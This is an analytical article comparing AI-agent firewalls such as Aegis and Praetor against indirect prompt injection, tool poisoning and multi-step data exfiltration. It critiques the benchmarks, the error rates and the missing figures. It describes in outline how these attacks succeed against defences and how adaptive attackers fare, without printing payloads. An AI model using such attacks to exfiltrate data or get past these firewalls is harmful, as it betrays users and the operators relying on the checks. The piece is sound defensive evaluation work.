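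Even a simple list of permitted tools could have narrowed the gap. In the multi-step exfiltration tests, Praetor stopped 42% of attempts in customer service, 15% in operating-system automation and 28% in database administration because the final tool wasn't one the agent used. The average is about 28%. If a list of permitted tools had stopped the same share of the exfiltration attempts that got past Aegis, Aegis's rate for that family would have fallen from 35% to about 25%, and its overall rate from 12.8% to about 10.8%. The true effect could be smaller, because Aegis may already have stopped many of those attempts for other reasons.

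Dang's account of these blocks is inconsistent. He gives `read_db` as an example of a tool that the customer-service agent never uses, but says elsewhere that three of its permitted paths end in `read_db`. The 42% is therefore uncertain too.

A related problem is that the normal traces came from the ToolBench benchmark, while the attacks came from Agent Security Bench. Calls from different benchmarks can differ in tool names and argument style whether or not they are harmful, so Praetor may have stopped some attacks because they looked different from ToolBench calls. Dang would need to run legitimate tasks from Agent Security Bench through Praetor to rule this out, and he reports no such test.

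Praetor's lead also depends on its limits on the meaning of text, not just its memory of earlier calls. When Dang turned those limits off, the success rate of tool poisoning rose from 3.0% to 18.5%, about three times the 6.0% with Aegis's scan.

Dang tested Praetor against attackers who had obtained part of its training data. Those with 10%, 50% and 90% of the customer-service traces succeeded in 0.0%, 0.3% and 0.8% of attempts, respectively. The comparison favours Aegis in that he reports no attacks adapted to it in the same way, even though its patterns are public and his threat model assumes that attackers know them.

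### Settings with less routine

Dang also tested Praetor on a travel planner and a research agent, whose tasks can take many different paths:

| Setting | Tools | Indirect injection | Multi-step exfiltration | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 15 | 2.6% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Operating-system automation | 45 | 5.9% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Travel planner | 32 | 12.4% | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Research agent | 64 | 18.2% | 6.8% | 12.6% |

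The travel planner has fewer tools than the operating-system agent but more than twice its attack success rate. The number of tools alone is therefore a poor guide, and a buyer should also consider how predictable the agent's work is.

Dang gives no score for Aegis in the last two settings, nor for an agent without a firewall. He compares the research agent's 12.6% with the 12.8% that Aegis scored in the structured settings, but those settings may have been easier or harder to attack. The test therefore doesn't show which firewall is safer for a general-purpose assistant.

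### How much the speed difference matters

Praetor was faster than Aegis with every number of tools that Dang tested. Its median delay per call was 2.2 milliseconds with 10 tools, 2.6 with 100 and 2.3 with 500. Aegis's median delay rose from 8.2 milliseconds with 10 tools to 65.0 with 500, so Praetor was between 3.7 and 28.3 times as fast.

The increase for Aegis is surprising because the gateway's work in Yuan and colleagues' design depends on the size of the call and the number of policies, so adding tools shouldn't slow the gateway down by itself. Dang attributes Praetor's advantage to Aegis's extraction and scanning, which explains why Aegis is slower but not why it slows down further as tools are added. Perhaps the larger agents had more policies or longer calls, or the tested version did something that the paper doesn't describe.

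Praetor also received calls over a Unix socket, a fast local connection, while Aegis received them over HTTP. This may account for part of the difference.

Few people would notice the difference in speed between the two firewalls in most agents. Over a task with 20 calls, it adds up to 0.12 seconds for a small agent and about 1.25 seconds for one with 500 tools. If the model takes between 1 and 30 seconds to choose each call, choosing all 20 takes between 20 seconds and 10 minutes. Speed matters more when one gateway serves thousands of agents. Praetor handled about 12,500 calls a second in a synthetic test, but Dang gives no throughput figure for Aegis.

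### Why 1.2% and 2.0% aren't comparable

The published error rates for Aegis and Praetor aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of calls and the other is a share of tasks. Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of legitimate calls in its developers' test, while Praetor made 2.0% of legitimate tasks fail.

Praetor wrongly stopped 12 calls across 100 tasks, and two of the tasks failed. Dang doesn't report how many calls the tasks contained, so the rate per call is unknown. It would be 2.4% if the tasks averaged 5 calls each, or 1.2%, the same as Aegis's rate, if they averaged 10.

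A conversion in the other direction needs an assumption about how often a wrong stop ruins a task. For Praetor, there was one failed task for every six wrong stops. If the same ratio held for Aegis, its results over 100 tasks would be:

| Calls per task | Wrong stops at 1.2% | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 20 | 24 | 4 |

With 10 calls per task, the two firewalls would have the same error rate. But if wrong stops were independent and each one made its task fail, Aegis would cause about 11% of 10-call tasks to fail. So given the 1.2% figure, Aegis could be better than Praetor, equal to it or much worse.

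The legitimate tasks also differed. Praetor's 100 tasks came from the same collection as its training traces, which made them easier than tasks from a new source would have been.

The simplest way to compare the firewalls would have been to run Aegis on the same 100 tasks. Dang's paper gives no false positive rate or benign task failure rate for Aegis.

This gap can change which firewall a company should buy. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, 10 of which contain an attack. At the measured rates, switching from Aegis to Praetor would prevent about one successful attack a month. If Praetor's benign task failure rate were one percentage point higher than Aegis's, the switch would also cause about 100 more failed tasks a month. It would be worthwhile if a successful attack did more harm than about 94 failed tasks. If Praetor's rate were lower, the switch would reduce both successful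 attacks and failed tasks. Dang's results don't show which case applies.

### High detection with no information

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, the paper that tested the Cisco scanner of MCP tool descriptions, gives a more extreme example of why detection rates need false positive rates beside them:

| Tool | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
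| Cisco scanner | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Another tool in the same test | 100% | 100% |

The second tool flagged every session, so it would rank far ahead by attacks caught, but its alarms gave no information about which sessions were malicious. The Cisco scanner was no more useful in this test, because it flagged harmless sessions slightly more often than malicious ones. Flagging 16% of the sessions at random would have worked about as well.

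A low attack success rate can also be misleading if the defence stops the agent from doing its normal work. *PromptArmor* compares its filter with several other defences, including Tool Filter, which reduced attack success to 0.79% but made the agent much less useful, apparently because it removed tools the agent needed.

The paper also measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes during an attack. The agent completed 76.35% with PromptArmor on the model o4-mini, compared with 64.27% for the baseline, because PromptArmor removed the injected instruction and the agent could continue its work. A firewall that blocks the harmful call leaves the instruction in the model's input, so the agent may try again or give up on the user's request. Two firewalls could therefore have the same attack success rate, and the same rate of failed legitimate tasks when there is no attack, but differ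 in how many tasks the agent completes during one.

### When the benchmark is at fault

The model guard that Quincozes and colleagues tested on new attacks comes from *Indirect Prompt Injections*, by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. The guard has an input firewall, the Minimizer, which trims a call's arguments, and an output firewall, the Sanitizer, which cleans the tool's result.

The guard scored well on AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench, InjecAgent and τ-bench, but the researchers also used these results to question the benchmarks. They found flawed measures of success, bugs in the code and attacks that were too weak. They published corrections for AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and showed that attackers could still get past their own two firewalls.

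Each of these flaws can distort a comparison:

- **A poor measure of success** can change the scores without any change in the agent's behaviour. On INFUSE, for example, a language-model judge counted more runs as compromised than a rule-based check did.
- **A mistake in the code** can make an attack fail whatever the defence does, and every firewall then gets credit for stopping it.
- **Weak attacks** push all the scores towards zero, so they no longer distinguish good defences from mediocre ones. This may have happened with direct injection in Dang's test, where PromptArmor, Aegis and Praetor all scored between 1.5% and 2.0%.

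Dang doesn't say whether he used the corrected version of Agent Security Bench. If he didn't, the flaws could have affected both firewalls, though not necessarily equally.

Yuan and colleagues chart how well Aegis, AgentDojo and ToolEmu cover seven categories of attack. Aegis leads, but that doesn't help anyone choose a firewall, because the other two are test environments that were never meant to stop calls in a working agent. The researchers describe the chart as illustrative. Their feature table has the same limitation, because it compares Aegis with three test suites and three logging platforms, but no other firewall.

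### What a fair comparison must publish

A fair comparison needs the same figures for every firewall, from the same attacks and the same legitimate work. In Dang's comparison, many of them are missing:

| Figure | Aegis | Praetor |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, structured settings | 12.8% | 2.2% |
| Attack success, open-ended settings | Missing | 8.6% and 12.6% |
| Attack success when attackers adapt to the firewall | Missing | 1.2% with 100 tries per target |
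| False positive rate per call | Missing | Missing |
| Benign task failure rate | Missing | 2.0% |
| User's tasks completed during attacks | Missing | Missing |
| Calls held for a person, and time to review them | Missing | Missing |
| Median delay per call | 8.2 to 65.0 ms | 2.2 to 2.6 ms |

Reports should also give the attack success rate without a firewall for each setting. A 5% success rate with a firewall is impressive if 80% of the attacks work without one, but not if only 6% do. Reports should give the number of different attacks as well as the number of attempts, and list the results by attack family so that readers can see whether one family decides the ranking.

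A comparison should also report how many rules someone wrote for each firewall, how many traces it learned from and how many hours this preparation took. One fair approach is to give each firewall's developers the same description of the agent, the same sample of normal work and the same amount of time. Another is to report each firewall's results both with its standard settings and after this preparation. The difference would show a company how much its own effort could improve the result.

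Readers also need to know the repository, version and hash of the code that ran, along with its settings, its policies and any language model it used. The report should state whether a held call counts as stopped and, if the firewall learns, what it had learned before the first attack.

Finally, the researchers should release the attacks, the legitimate tasks and each firewall's decision on every call. Dang's paper says the traces, attacks and code will be available upon acceptance or on request. The support company could use the individual decisions to leave out attacks its agent can't face and give more weight to fraudulent payments. It could also run the same attacks and tasks through a firewall the researchers didn't test.
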